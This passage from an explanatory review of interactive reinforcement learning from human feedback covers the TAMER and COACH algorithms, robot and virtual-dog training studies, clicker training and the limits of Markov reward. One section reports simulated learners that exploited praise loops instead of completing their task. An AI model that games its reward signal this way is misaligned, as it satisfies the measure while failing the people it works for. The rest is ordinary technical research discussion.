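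The results fit the advantage function only in part. A dog that repeats its usual "alright" route hasn't changed its behaviour, so its step should earn about zero, but it received the lowest average feedback, though the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps people compare the dog both with its past behaviour and with what they want, and lose patience when it doesn't improve. The experiment shows that a dog's past behaviour can change whether feedback is positive or negative, but it doesn't show that people calculate an advantage.

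It is also limited evidence, because it concerns a single step and the researchers had told participants how good the dog was. The paper does not give the number of participants, but a rough estimate from the averages, spreads and test statistics is 20 people in each group.

### Silence and hints

Trainers also differ in what they mean when they give no feedback. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from different sides of the screen. Some trainers rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Others rewarded correct moves and otherwise did nothing, so their silence meant "wrong". A few punished wrong moves and otherwise did nothing, so their silence meant "right".

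SABL uses a model of feedback that allows for these differences. The model assumes that a trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ⁺ after a move that seems right, and stays silent with probability μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. The chance of silence is then

- after a correct move: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong move: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If a trainer mainly uses praise, with ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence follows a correct move 18% of the time and a wrong move 82% of the time, so it is fairly strong evidence that the move was wrong. If the trainer mainly uses punishment, the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ are swapped, and silence is equally strong evidence that the move was right. If both are 0.1, silence is not evidence either way.

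Mostly-praise trainers are common enough to matter. In the first two studies, for which Loftin and colleagues had recruited dog trainers, participants used this strategy in 125 of 227 training sessions. In a third study, paid online workers used it in 59 of 519 sessions and used both reward and punishment in nearly all the rest. Trainers changed strategy partway through 22 of the 144 sessions in the first study, most often from mostly praise to both reward and punishment.

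A trainer who mostly gave praise could have had trouble with Nexi, which repeats its first action until someone presses a button. If that action was wrong, the trainer couldn't silently wait for a better one, and would have to press the disapproval button or move the object to a position where the action was right. Knox used both buttons, so this problem did not arise in 2013.

Some trainers use reward to tell the learner what to do next, which none of the four readings covers. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The trainers could send positive or negative messages about the whole situation or about an object they clicked on. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it sat on the shelf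 in front of Sophie. The robot had done nothing useful with it yet, so the researchers took the reward to mean "use this". Knox and colleagues also noticed something similar in informal tests on Nexi.

Sophie's algorithm ignored which object people had clicked on, and many of them stopped using these messages once they saw no effect. But the number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three-quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall. In interviews, participants said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even when Sophie did not react at once. This is compatible with the falling rewards in the garden, because a trainer may praise more often but less warmly. In the garden, people had to respond to every step, and the researchers measured how strongly they did so. With Sophie, people chose when to respond.

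### One algorithm, two behaviours, different results

In their last three experiments, each with 180 participants, Ho and colleagues had people train virtual learners that actually responded to feedback. Four of the six types of learner tried to maximise the feedback. The other two started with a list of possible policies and used each piece of feedback as evidence about which one the trainer wanted. The learner appeared as a dog in two of the experiments and as a child in the third.

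All six types learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably finished the route. The maximisers tended to keep collecting praise instead of finishing. Maximisers that could plan with a map of the garden did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that earned praise. The trainers didn't correct this by praising intermediate steps less, though they could have. In simulations, an artificial trainer taught all six types by rewarding only arrival and punishing wrong steps.

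This experiment did not test teaching separate behaviours, because "stay on the path" and "go into the house" were parts of one task. But it shows that someone who taught a maximiser only to stay on the path would wrongly conclude that it could learn properly from human reward. The same algorithm would then fail on a behaviour with an end point, even though the trainer was using praise in the same way.

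An algorithm that treats a comparison as a label has a different weakness. In the garden example, trampling the flowers is worth 0, the detour 3 and the shortest route 4. The owner of a dog that tramples the flowers gives the detour +3 and, once the dog has adopted it, gives the shortest route +1. Each response accurately measures the improvement, but a learner that stores them as labels will rate the detour above the shortest route and go back to it until enough disapproval has accumulated. This problem doesn't arise when a behaviour has no useful halfway stage, because the owner has nothing to praise along the way.

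MacGlashan and colleagues compared three algorithms in a similar grid, with a program in place of the human trainer. One was Q-learning, a standard method for maximising reward over time.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, penalty in forbidden cells | Learned the task | Could fail | Did poorly, but reasonably well when feedback also reached earlier actions |
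| Reward for every correct step, with extra at the goal | Did poorly | Did well | Did well |
| Score for improvement on the current policy | Mostly did poorly; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

The goal was the same throughout, and only the way of giving feedback changed. The last row probably overstates COACH's performance, because the program calculated improvement from the learner's exact policy, which a person can only estimate by watching. The test may also understate TAMER's performance. Its simplified version of TAMER added up all the feedback for an action, whereas the version on Nexi averaged it, so the failure rate does not apply directly to the robot.

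## The TurtleBot robot: two methods compared, and how one forgot

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a physical robot, a TurtleBot, in five behaviours, and then tried the same five with TAMER. They built two of the behaviours from parts taught one after the other, so the learner had to keep one part while it learned the next, which Nexi never had to do. COACH learned all five behaviours and TAMER learned three.

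### How COACH turns feedback into a policy

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic method has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which scores the policy's actions using a running estimate of value. In COACH, the human trainer takes the critic's place and scores the actions.

The ideal score is the advantage from the previous section, Q(s, a) − V(s). V is an average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one:

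V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. Suppose that, when the robot sees a ball, staying still is worth 4 and moving forward is worth 0.

| Probability of staying | V | Advantage of staying | Advantage of moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | +0.04 | −3.96 |

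As staying becomes a habit, V rises towards 4 and the praise for staying shrinks to almost nothing, while a lapse brings strong disapproval. A trainer who gives feedback like this can stop once the behaviour is right. The virtual-dog study found that real trainers only approximate this pattern.

The next step is to change the policy. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and ρ for the discounted reward that the policy earns on average. A standard theorem gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest:

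∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the learner is in state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that increases the probability of action a. The formula moves θ in each action's direction in proportion to that action's value.

The learner doesn't need to work out the whole sum, because each step it takes is a sample from it. Common actions come up more often than rare ones, and dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this. With α for the step size and f for the trainer's feedback, the update is

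Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Either Q or the advantage can serve as f. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so the gradients ∇π(s, a) add up to zero across the actions. Subtracting V(s) from every action's Q value, which gives the advantage, therefore makes no difference on average. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that a learner whose trainer gives the advantage as feedback will reach a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change can improve.

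For example, suppose each action has a preference score, and its probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the actions. If there are two actions with equal scores, each has a probability of 50%. With α = 1, a single reward of +1 for staying raises its score by 0.5 and lowers the other action's score by 0.5, so the probability of staying rises to 73%. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to 27%, and no feedback would have left it at 50%.

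*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* points out that COACH gives early and late steps equal weight, as if γ were 1, although the theorem discounts late ones. Suppose one route gives a reward of 10 immediately and another gives 4 and then 10. The first is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would favour the second at any γ. According to the paper, the original argument holds for advantage feedback, but the problem arises when trainers give ordinary rewards or label actions as right or wrong. The paper's corrected version, E-COACH, did well with all three kinds of feedback in a simulated grid.

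### Thirty decisions a second

The TurtleBot is a wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to move forward, move backward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or do nothing. Nobody can judge each of 30 decisions a second, so the researchers used a version called Real-time COACH, which applies each reward to a stretch of recent behaviour.

The trainer, one of the co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller to give +1, +4 or −1 and to pause training. COACH assumed a delay of six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, so a press referred first to the decision the robot had made six steps earlier. An eligibility trace then carried the reward further back. A trace, e, is a fading record of the pushes from past decisions:

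e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

Each step multiplies a past decision's share of the trace by λ, a number between 0 and 1. For +1 and −1 the researchers set λ to 0.95, so a decision half a second further back received 46% of the full effect, and one a second further back received 21%. For +4 they set λ to 0.9999, so a decision ten seconds further back received 97%, and one two minutes further back received 70%.

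The +4 button therefore had a much larger effect than four times the ordinary reward. A single press could strengthen nearly everything the robot had done in the session, because every behaviour took less than two minutes to train and the published algorithm never clears its traces during training. That is useful after a long sequence of good actions, but it also strengthens any mistakes along the way.

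The researchers designed the robot's inputs by hand for a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Their software measured how much of each object's colour appeared in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid over the camera image. It then converted each amount into three values, which reached their maximum at different amounts of colour. Because an object fills more of the image when it is close, these values gave the learner a rough measure of distance. Each action's preference score was a weighted sum of these inputs, plus a small term that applied even when neither object was in view.

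On the robot, they also changed the update slightly so that feedback adjusted the chosen action's score directly instead of through the probabilities. They chose this variant because it responds faster, but the convergence argument above does not directly apply to it.

### Three behaviours taught directly and two built from parts

The researchers used the same settings, inputs and actions for all five behaviours, so COACH meets the condition of an unchanged algorithm more clearly than TAMER did on Nexi. Four of the behaviours involve the ball:

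| Behaviour | When the ball is far away | When the ball is near |
|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach | Back away |
| Hide | Turn away | Back away |
| Ball following | Approach | Stop |
| Alternate | Approach | Turn away, then go to the cylinder |

In the fifth, cylinder navigation, the robot drives to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the first three of the five behaviours directly, using only the ball. COACH learned each of the five in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. The robot makes about 3,600 decisions in two minutes, whereas Nexi learned its quickest behaviour in fewer than 200 actions.

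The five behaviours are evidence only that the robot can learn each one when it is trained separately. Push–pull requires the robot to approach a distant ball, while the hide behaviour requires it to turn away. The camera image doesn't show which one the trainer wants, so no single policy based on these inputs could do both.

Alternate is a small test of whether the robot can remember two lessons. The trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was near, with no cylinder involved, and then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. Finally, the researchers introduced both objects. A robot that remembered both lessons would go to the ball, turn away, see the cylinder, go to it, turn away and see the ball again. The robot trained with COACH did this. It had never practised the full cycle, so it could succeed only if it still remembered the ball lesson after learning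 the cylinder lesson.

The objects served as cues, and the researchers had given each colour its own inputs. Training with only the cylinder in view should therefore have changed the weights for the cylinder and barely affected those for the ball. This makes the test easier than one in which the robot must respond to the same ball with different actions at different times.

To teach cylinder navigation, the trainer used luring, a method from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. The long trace strengthened the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. Both the cylinder and the ball were in view during that sequence, so the actions became linked to the cylinder too, and the robot later went to it without the ball.

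TAMER learned push–pull, hide and ball following. MacGlashan and colleagues chose it for comparison because, as far as they knew, it was the only method of this kind that had worked on a similar robot, Nexi. Their result gives the 2013 claim some independent support, because a different team, using a different robot and trainer, taught TAMER three behaviours without changing its settings.

TAMER failed to learn the other two behaviours. After the lesson with the cylinder, the robot had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course when it was supposed to go to the ball. Even for the three behaviours TAMER did learn, the trainer often had to repeat feedback for earlier decisions after teaching a new one.

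The failure with the lure has a simpler explanation. TAMER spread each press over the roughly 18 decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. That window is too short to cover the approach to the cylinder, whatever the trainer meant by the reward. The failure is evidence for long traces, but only weak evidence on whether people's feedback resembles an advantage.

### How praise can erase the behaviour it rewards

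To find out why TAMER forgot, the researchers built a simpler test. The robot had to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and move forward if it could see only the cylinder. The trainer showed it the ball alone and rewarded staying still with many rapid presses, which added up to a large label, then showed it the cylinder alone and rewarded moving forward. When both objects appeared together, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot then moved forward.

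Suppose that, with both objects in view, TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays and receives +1. TAMER treats this as a correction to its prediction, which was 4 too high. If it moves the prediction three-quarters of the way to the new label, the result is

5 + ¾ × (1 − 5) = 2

COACH adds the reward to the score instead. With the same starting scores and step size, the score for staying rises to 5 + ¾ × 1 = 5.75.

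| | Staying | Moving forward | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 5 | 3 | Stays |
| TAMER after one +1 | 2 | 3 | Moves forward |
| COACH after one +1 | 5.75 | 3 | Stays |

TAMER compares each reward with the one it predicted, so praise weaker than predicted works as punishment. COACH compares the reward with zero, so praise always makes the action more likely.

A TAMER that learned more slowly would only delay the problem. If each single press moved the prediction for staying one-tenth of the way to 1, the prediction would drop below 3 after seven presses. Nexi's version averages the labels of similar past examples. If it had ten examples of staying labelled 5 and used the nearest three, one new label of 1 could lower the average to 3.67, and a second could lower it to 2.33.

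The second lesson exposes the fault. If the trainer had never taught the robot to move forward, the predicted reward for that action would have been 0, and a prediction of 2 for staying still would have been enough to keep the robot in place. A trainer who teaches one behaviour at a time and resets the learner between them may never see the problem, because the wrong actions have usually earned disapproval or nothing. When one learner has to retain several behaviours, actions that earned strong praise in one situation can compete with the right action in another.

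This test is not strictly a case of interference, since the final +1 was praise for the behaviour it damaged. But in alternate, the damage appeared after training on a different object. MacGlashan and colleagues say both happened because new feedback changes the predictions for similar situations. This is plausible for alternate, but they demonstrated it only in the constructed test. Since each colour had separate inputs, the cylinder lesson should have had little effect on predictions about the ball unless both objects were in view or the software confused their colours.

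The fault also depends on the version of TAMER. The simplified version used in the simulated grid added rewards up, so a small positive reward could never lower the total. Apart from the trace, this update is almost the same as the one COACH used on the robot. COACH avoids this kind of forgetting because it adds rewards instead of treating them as target values, and a designer could do the same without assuming that people judge improvement.

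### How much the comparison supports

The TurtleBot results are qualitative. The researchers published a video and described what the robot did, but they did not report success rates or the number of attempts, and they did not measure how much of an earlier lesson the robot retained after a later one.

The trainer's way of giving rewards also suited COACH. In every case the trainer gave larger rewards for larger improvements and less praise as a behaviour became established, two strategies COACH is designed to use. TAMER treats weaker praise as a lower label, so the same strategies encourage forgetting. If the trainer had rewarded each correct action equally throughout, the prediction for staying would not have fallen. But many ordinary trainers give less praise over time, which puts a method that needs such consistency at a disadvantage.

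The researchers ran TAMER with settings they describe as typical for fast decisions and do not report tuning it for this robot. Each press affected about 18 decisions on the TurtleBot, compared with at most two on Nexi. TAMER might have done better on the TurtleBot with slower decisions or a model that kept old examples. The comparison shows that this version of TAMER forgot with this trainer, and the constructed test shows one way this can happen.

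### Learning from pixels: Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

Later versions of both methods used neural networks, so designers no longer had to build the inputs by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) taught a program to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. They first trained a network to compress the images, without any human feedback, and then froze it. A smaller network learned to predict the trainer's reward from the compressed images. It learned from each piece of feedback immediately, and every ten steps it trained again on a sample of all the feedback so far, a technique called replay.

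After 10 minutes of practice, nine people each trained the program for 15 minutes. In six cases, it played better than its trainer after training. The original TAMER, which predicts reward with a linear formula, learned nothing useful from the same game screens in that time.

The experiment covered one game and did not test whether a learner could acquire several behaviours, but it does show a difficulty with keeping an algorithm unchanged. Trainers often waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues therefore spread credit over a window of nearly four seconds, which worked better than a distribution from earlier TAMER research that favoured more recent actions. The window used on Nexi had ended at 0.8 seconds. A designer who wants to teach bowling and steering with one fixed algorithm has to find a window that suits both.

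*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH and compared it with COACH and Deep TAMER in Minecraft. Littman, a co-author, had also worked on the TurtleBot experiment. The learner saw images of a square room with a gold block in the middle and could move forward or turn left or right. Two of the researchers taught it to walk to the block and, in separate trials, to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Teaching each behaviour took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 presses.

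Here too, the researchers trained each behaviour separately with the same settings, although they had first tuned those settings informally. Both deep methods learned to reach the block. Deep COACH also learned to patrol the room, while Deep TAMER moved along the edge and stopped often.

The older COACH did poorly at both. Its policy sometimes settled so firmly on one action that no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues suspect this happened because the policy mapped many inputs directly to a few actions. The update rule may be another cause. In the two-action example above, a −1 for an action with a probability of 99% changes its score by only 0.01, so a strong preference is hard to change. That helps a learner keep an old behaviour but makes it harder to teach a new one in its place. Deep COACH includes a term that keeps the probabilities closer together, so that a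 few presses can change the preferred action.

Deep COACH also forgot. Late in the patrol task, it sometimes cut through the middle of the room after a few unlucky replay updates, but it usually recovered after a few more. In some Deep TAMER trials, the forgetting was permanent. Both learners forgot while training on a single behaviour, so learning a new task was not the cause.

Arumugam and colleagues argue that the frozen image network would let a trainer teach further tasks by changing only the feedback, without restarting the algorithm. They did not test this, and replaying old feedback could interfere with learning a new task. Deep COACH kept all its feedback and sampled from it evenly, so if a trainer gave 80 presses for one behaviour and then 20 for a conflicting one, four-fifths of the sample would still come from the first. The old feedback would help the learner retain the first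 behaviour if a cue distinguished the two, but without a cue it would hinder learning the second.

### Later work on feedback and forgetting

Researchers have since extended these methods. *GUIDE* (2024) adapted Deep TAMER to continuous feedback and continuous actions, and *CREW* (2024) provides a shared platform for experiments in which people guide a learner in real time. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) added a filter for mistaken feedback to Deep COACH. Given a small set of reliable examples, the method could handle errors in up to 40% of the feedback, though the paper left a study with human trainers to future work.

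Some recent projects concern the trainers. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how a robot's appearance relates to overly positive feedback. Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, had primary-school pupils teach a robot by evaluating its actions. Children are very different from the co-author who trained the TurtleBot, and their feedback may not follow the pattern that COACH assumes.

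Research on large robot models tests retention more directly, though without human reward. In *HINT-WAM* (2026), further training on new tasks cut average success on four older sets of tasks from 96.55% to below 45% with every method tested, unless the model also rehearsed old data. With rehearsal, the best method came within 1.5% of the original model's performance.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) reports similar forgetting on a real robot that makes sandwiches. Just after learning its first task, the robot completed all four steps. Without replay, it left out the steak after learning one more task, and after four more it completed no steps. With replay, it could still make the first sandwich after four more tasks, but it placed the ingredients less precisely. An instruction named the ingredient each time, but without replay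 this cue did not prevent forgetting.

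## The animated dog Terence: keeping tricks apart by spoken cue

In the TurtleBot lessons, a ball and a cylinder could serve as cues because each lesson concerned one of the two objects. Most dog tricks involve no object. A dog may be standing in the same place with the same person whether its owner wants it to sit, beg or shake a paw, so the owner says a word to indicate which trick to do.

Blumberg and colleagues (2002), in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, built an animated dog called Terence that learns spoken cues along with the tricks. They borrowed clicker training from animal trainers. The trainer first teaches the animal that a click means food is coming, then clicks at the exact moment it does something right. Blumberg had also worked on Sydney K9.0, an earlier animated character that learned from a clicker, which Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000) described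 in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*.

### How Terence learns a trick and its name

Terence chooses what to do from a list of pairs. Each pair links a percept (something the program can detect) to an action. The pair also has a value, which reflects how much reward the action has brought, and a reliability, which reflects how consistently the action has brought reward.

At first the pair for sitting is very general, so Terence may sit whatever is going on. When a reward arrives, the program credits the action that came just before it. If the trainer rewards sitting, the value of the sitting pair rises and Terence sits more often.

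The trainer then begins to say "sit" when the dog sits. The program has no model of the word, so it builds one from the utterances it heard during rewarded sits. The reward marks a good action and also indicates which sounds belong together, so the program doesn't have to sort every noise in the room into words first. Blumberg and colleagues present this as their main contribution. They argue that learning what to perceive, what to do and how to connect the two is easier when the learner works on all three at once.

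Suppose, for illustration, that Terence sits 20 times, ten of them after hearing the word "sit". The trainer rewards nine of those ten sits and one of the others. Sitting has then earned a reward 50% of the time overall, but 90% of the time after the word. Because the word makes a clear difference to the reward, the program creates a more specific pair that joins "hears 'sit'" to "sit". From then on the trainer rewards sitting only on cue. Sitting at other times earns nothing, so the value of the general pair falls and Terence gradually stops sitting unasked.

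The trainer can teach begging in the same way. The pair of hearing "beg" and begging has its own value, so rewards for begging on cue don't change the value of sitting on cue, and one learner can learn both tricks.

Terence's learning algorithm seems to stay unchanged across tricks, though this is a little harder to judge because Terence acquires new inputs (its word models) and new actions as it learns. The program adds these itself, by the same rules for every trick, whereas the researchers working on Nexi in 2012 picked features by hand to suit a particular behaviour. It seems fair to count Terence's additions as results of learning, like the estimates in the toy robot's table.

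### What the demonstration showed

Blumberg and colleagues demonstrated Terence in a video. The dog sits on cue, learns to walk in an S shape, and learns to shake its paw higher than before.

The trainer taught the S-shaped walk by luring the dog along the route as well as by reward, and the program turned the rewarded path into a new action. Luring carries far more information than a click. Suppose a walk has eight steps, and at each step the dog can go left, right or straight on. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 such walks, so a trainer who waited for the right one before clicking might wait a very long time. A lure leads the dog through the right walk at the first attempt, and the click only has to mark it as worth keeping. The ball that led the TurtleBot to the cylinder gave the same advantage. The S-shaped walk is therefore evidence that Terence can store a new movement, but poor evidence about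 what a person can teach with reward.

The higher paw shake is closer to teaching by reward. A trainer can teach it without a lure by clicking only for the higher shakes and gradually raising the height required, which Skinner called shaping.

The video shows that the parts work together, but it includes no success rates, no counts of the rewards each trick took, and no test of how well Terence performs an old trick after learning several new ones. The design makes it possible for Terence to retain several tricks at once, but the video doesn't show how many words Terence could learn before confusing them.

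*Sequence Learning by Backward Chaining in Synthetic Characters* extended a framework for teaching a virtual dog single commands to teach it sequences of actions. In backward chaining, the trainer teaches the last action first and then adds earlier ones in front of it. When the dog detects that a reward reliably follows a particular sequence, it combines the sequence into one action, and the trainer can then attach a spoken command to it. A learner that can store a sequence as a single action can therefore learn some of the sequences that Nexi could not.

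### The robot dog AIBO

*Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002) applied the same idea to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. AIBO has many built-in behaviours, including some that its owner will almost never see, such as certain dances. The trainer has to find one of these and attach a word to it.

A related patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, describes the method and a simpler one that failed. In the simpler version, the robot performed behaviours at random, and the trainer said "sit" whenever it sat. With many behaviours, the trainer had to wait too long for the right one. If 100 behaviours were equally likely, each would occur once in every 100 attempts on average.

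The clicker method shortens the search by giving the robot a map of its own behaviours. The map is a graph in which each behaviour is linked to those that can follow it, and each link has a probability. The trainer has two signals:

- **"Good"** prompts the robot to explore behaviours close to the one it has just performed.
- **"Bravo", or a pat on the head,** makes the robot store what it has just done and wait for a command word.

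The designers built in the meaning of "Bravo" and the pat. The robot learns the meaning of "good" by hearing it just before "Bravo" or a pat, preferably more than 30 times, much as a real dog learns what the clicker means. A quicker way is to press the robot's left front foot twice, which makes it register the next signal as its "good".

In the patent's example, the trainer wants the robot to dig. The robot sits down and tries behaviours that start from sitting. It pushes with both front legs, and the trainer says nothing. It lifts its left front leg as if to wave, and the trainer says "good" because this is closer to digging, which uses the same leg. When the robot then digs, the trainer says "Bravo" and adds the word "dig".

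The robot still has to work out what the word refers to, since "dig" might mean digging alone or the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. When it next hears the command, it performs the full sequence. If the trainer doesn't say "Bravo", the robot drops steps on later attempts until the trainer does. The same procedure can therefore teach a single action or a sequence, depending on when the trainer gives the final reward.

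AIBO's trainer gives more information than Knox did with his two buttons. "Good" and "Bravo" both express approval, but "Good" means "keep looking near here" and "Bravo" means "remember this". TAMER would treat them as smaller and larger amounts of the same approval. AIBO also starts with more ability, because it can already dig and only has to learn that the trainer wants it to.

The patent acknowledges that the map requires the trainer and the designer to agree about which behaviours are close to each other. A trainer who doesn't think of waving as a step towards digging will fail to say "good" when the robot waves. One remedy is to let each "good" raise the probability of the transition that earned it, so that the map adapts to the trainer. But all the tricks share that map, so teaching one trick would also change how the robot searches for the next. This could help with a similar trick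 and slow down a very different one.

Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the method is promising for unusual behaviours and sequences, and the patent reports no success rates. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) bears more directly on who was first. It describes a mobile robot that learned several distinct tasks from well-timed rewards, 16 years before Nexi. The rewards modified a single innate sequence of actions to produce all the tasks, whereas Nexi started with four separate movements and had to learn when to use each. The 2013 claim to be the first to do this with a robot depends on that difference.

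### Why two tricks in one situation need a cue

Suppose a trainer gives the command "sit" half the time and "beg" the other half, and gives the dog +1 for the right trick and −1 for the wrong one. A dog that cannot perceive the command has only one state to learn about. Half of its sits earn +1 and half earn −1, so sitting averages zero, as does begging.

| What the learner perceives | Average reward for sitting | Average reward for begging |
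|---|---|---|
| No command | 0 | 0 |
| "Sit" | +1 | −1 |
| "Beg" | −1 | +1 |

The trainer made no mistakes, and more training would only bring the averages closer to zero. A clicker trainer who rewards the right trick and otherwise stays silent has the same problem, with both averages at 0.5. If the first trainer instead wants sitting 70% of the time, the averages are +0.4 for sitting and −0.4 for begging. A learner that takes the action with the higher average will then always sit, even when the trainer clearly asks it to beg.

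Once the command is part of the state, as the lamp is in the toy example, the rewards no longer contradict each other, and the dog learns both tricks from a single stream of them.

The learner can find the right rule for each word even if it sometimes mishears the cue. Suppose it mistakes one word for the other 20% of the time. When it thinks it has heard "sit", the trainer wants sitting in 80% of cases, so sitting earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and begging earns −0.6. The learner will still perform the wrong trick one time in five until its hearing improves.

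A cue makes the rewards consistent but doesn't guarantee that the learner will remember. Terence is fairly safe from forgetting because each pair of word and action has its own stored value. In a neural network, the same weights are usually used for several cues, and new training can overwrite those weights. Without replay, the sandwich-making robot forgot its first task despite having such a cue.

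### What one reward function can specify

When the state includes the spoken cue, "sit when you hear 'sit' and beg when you hear 'beg'" is a single policy. A policy of this kind always has a reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) constructs one by listing the acceptable actions in each state, then giving 0 for any action on the list and −1 for any other. The learner is therefore penalised only when it departs from the list. The same construction works when the trainer adds more tricks and cues, which only make the list longer.

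Some goals cannot be taught without a cue. Suppose a trainer would accept a robot that always goes left or one that always goes right, but not one that mixes the two. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot express goals of this type.

The simplest case has two states, A and B, which the robot visits in turn whatever it does. Write a_L and a_R for the rewards for going left and right in A, and b_L and b_R for the rewards in B. Ignoring discounting, the four possible policies earn these totals in each round:

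| | Right or left in both states | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Left in A | a_L + b_L | a_L + b_R |
| Right in A | a_R + b_R | a_R + b_L |

Each column sums to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R. If both consistent policies earn the highest possible total, M, their column sums to 2M, and so does the mixed column. Neither mixed policy can earn more than M, so both must earn exactly M. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

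The result doesn't depend on the robot alternating between the states. Suppose "always left" and "always right" are both optimal from every state, and let V*(A) be the most discounted reward the robot can earn from A onwards. Then the robot can go either left or right in A and still earn V*(A), provided it acts optimally afterwards. The same argument applies in B. A robot that goes left in A and right in B therefore takes an optimal action at every step, so it also earns the maximum.

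Abel and colleagues use a version of this example in which the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states. Swapping the action names in one state gives the version above. They also give a larger example in a grid, where no reward singles out "always move in the same direction".

Abel and colleagues looked for such cases in small simulated environments. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any reward function made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward function. This became more common as the policies in a set became less alike, as they would be for a trainer who wants one reward to cover several very different behaviours.

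The same reasoning implies two other limits. If several actions are equally good, any random mixture of them is equally good too, so no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. If the robot always starts in the same place, reward cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches, as *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) also points out.

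None of this is a problem for the behaviours Knox taught Nexi, because each was a single rule with its own rewards. A trainer who would accept either "always left" or "always right" can pick one and teach it. The proof matters when one fixed reward function has to allow several behaviours and forbid mixtures of them.

Even then, a richer state can help. If the robot can perceive its own last move, the trainer can give +1 for repeating it and −1 for changing direction. The robot can then start in any direction, but after that it does best to keep going the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise notes that a simple way of constructing the state resolves the counterexample. The last move works as a cue that the robot supplies for itself. If only the trainer remembers the last move, the trainer will seem to the robot to praise and punish the same action at random, just as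 with sitting and begging.

### Whether one number is enough

The same point arises in a wider dispute about scalar reward, which is reward given as a single number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence in general, and that one number can represent a weighted combination of several goals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and that a learner needs a separate number for each objective.

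Their argument about changing goals is more relevant here. A learner that receives only one number learns only about the goal it is pursuing, so it has no useful knowledge to draw on when the reward changes sharply. With a separate number for each goal, it can learn about other goals while pursuing one. If a dog begs while its trainer is teaching it to sit, a single −1 records only that begging was wrong, whereas a pair of numbers could record that it was wrong for "sit" and right for "beg". The dog would then already know something about begging when the next lesson began.

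Separate numbers can also express the goal that a single reward could not. If the two consistent policies earn (0, 0) and the mixed ones earn (1, −1) and (−1, 1), only the consistent ones satisfy a rule that neither total may fall below zero.

For a trainer with a few tricks to teach, a spoken cue provides much of the benefit of a separate reward for each trick. Terence can switch from sitting to begging as soon as it hears the word, although its trainer gives only one reward at a time. It cannot learn about begging during a lesson in sitting, so each new trick needs its own lessons. Separate rewards would save some of those lessons, but the trainer would have to judge every action against every trick, including tricks nobody has asked for yet.

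## The chat agent Cobot: 254 people rewarding one agent

Cobot was a chat program in an online community called LambdaMOO. Many people with different wishes trained it, 13 years before the Nexi experiment. It used its trainers' identities as cues, whereas Terence used a spoken word.

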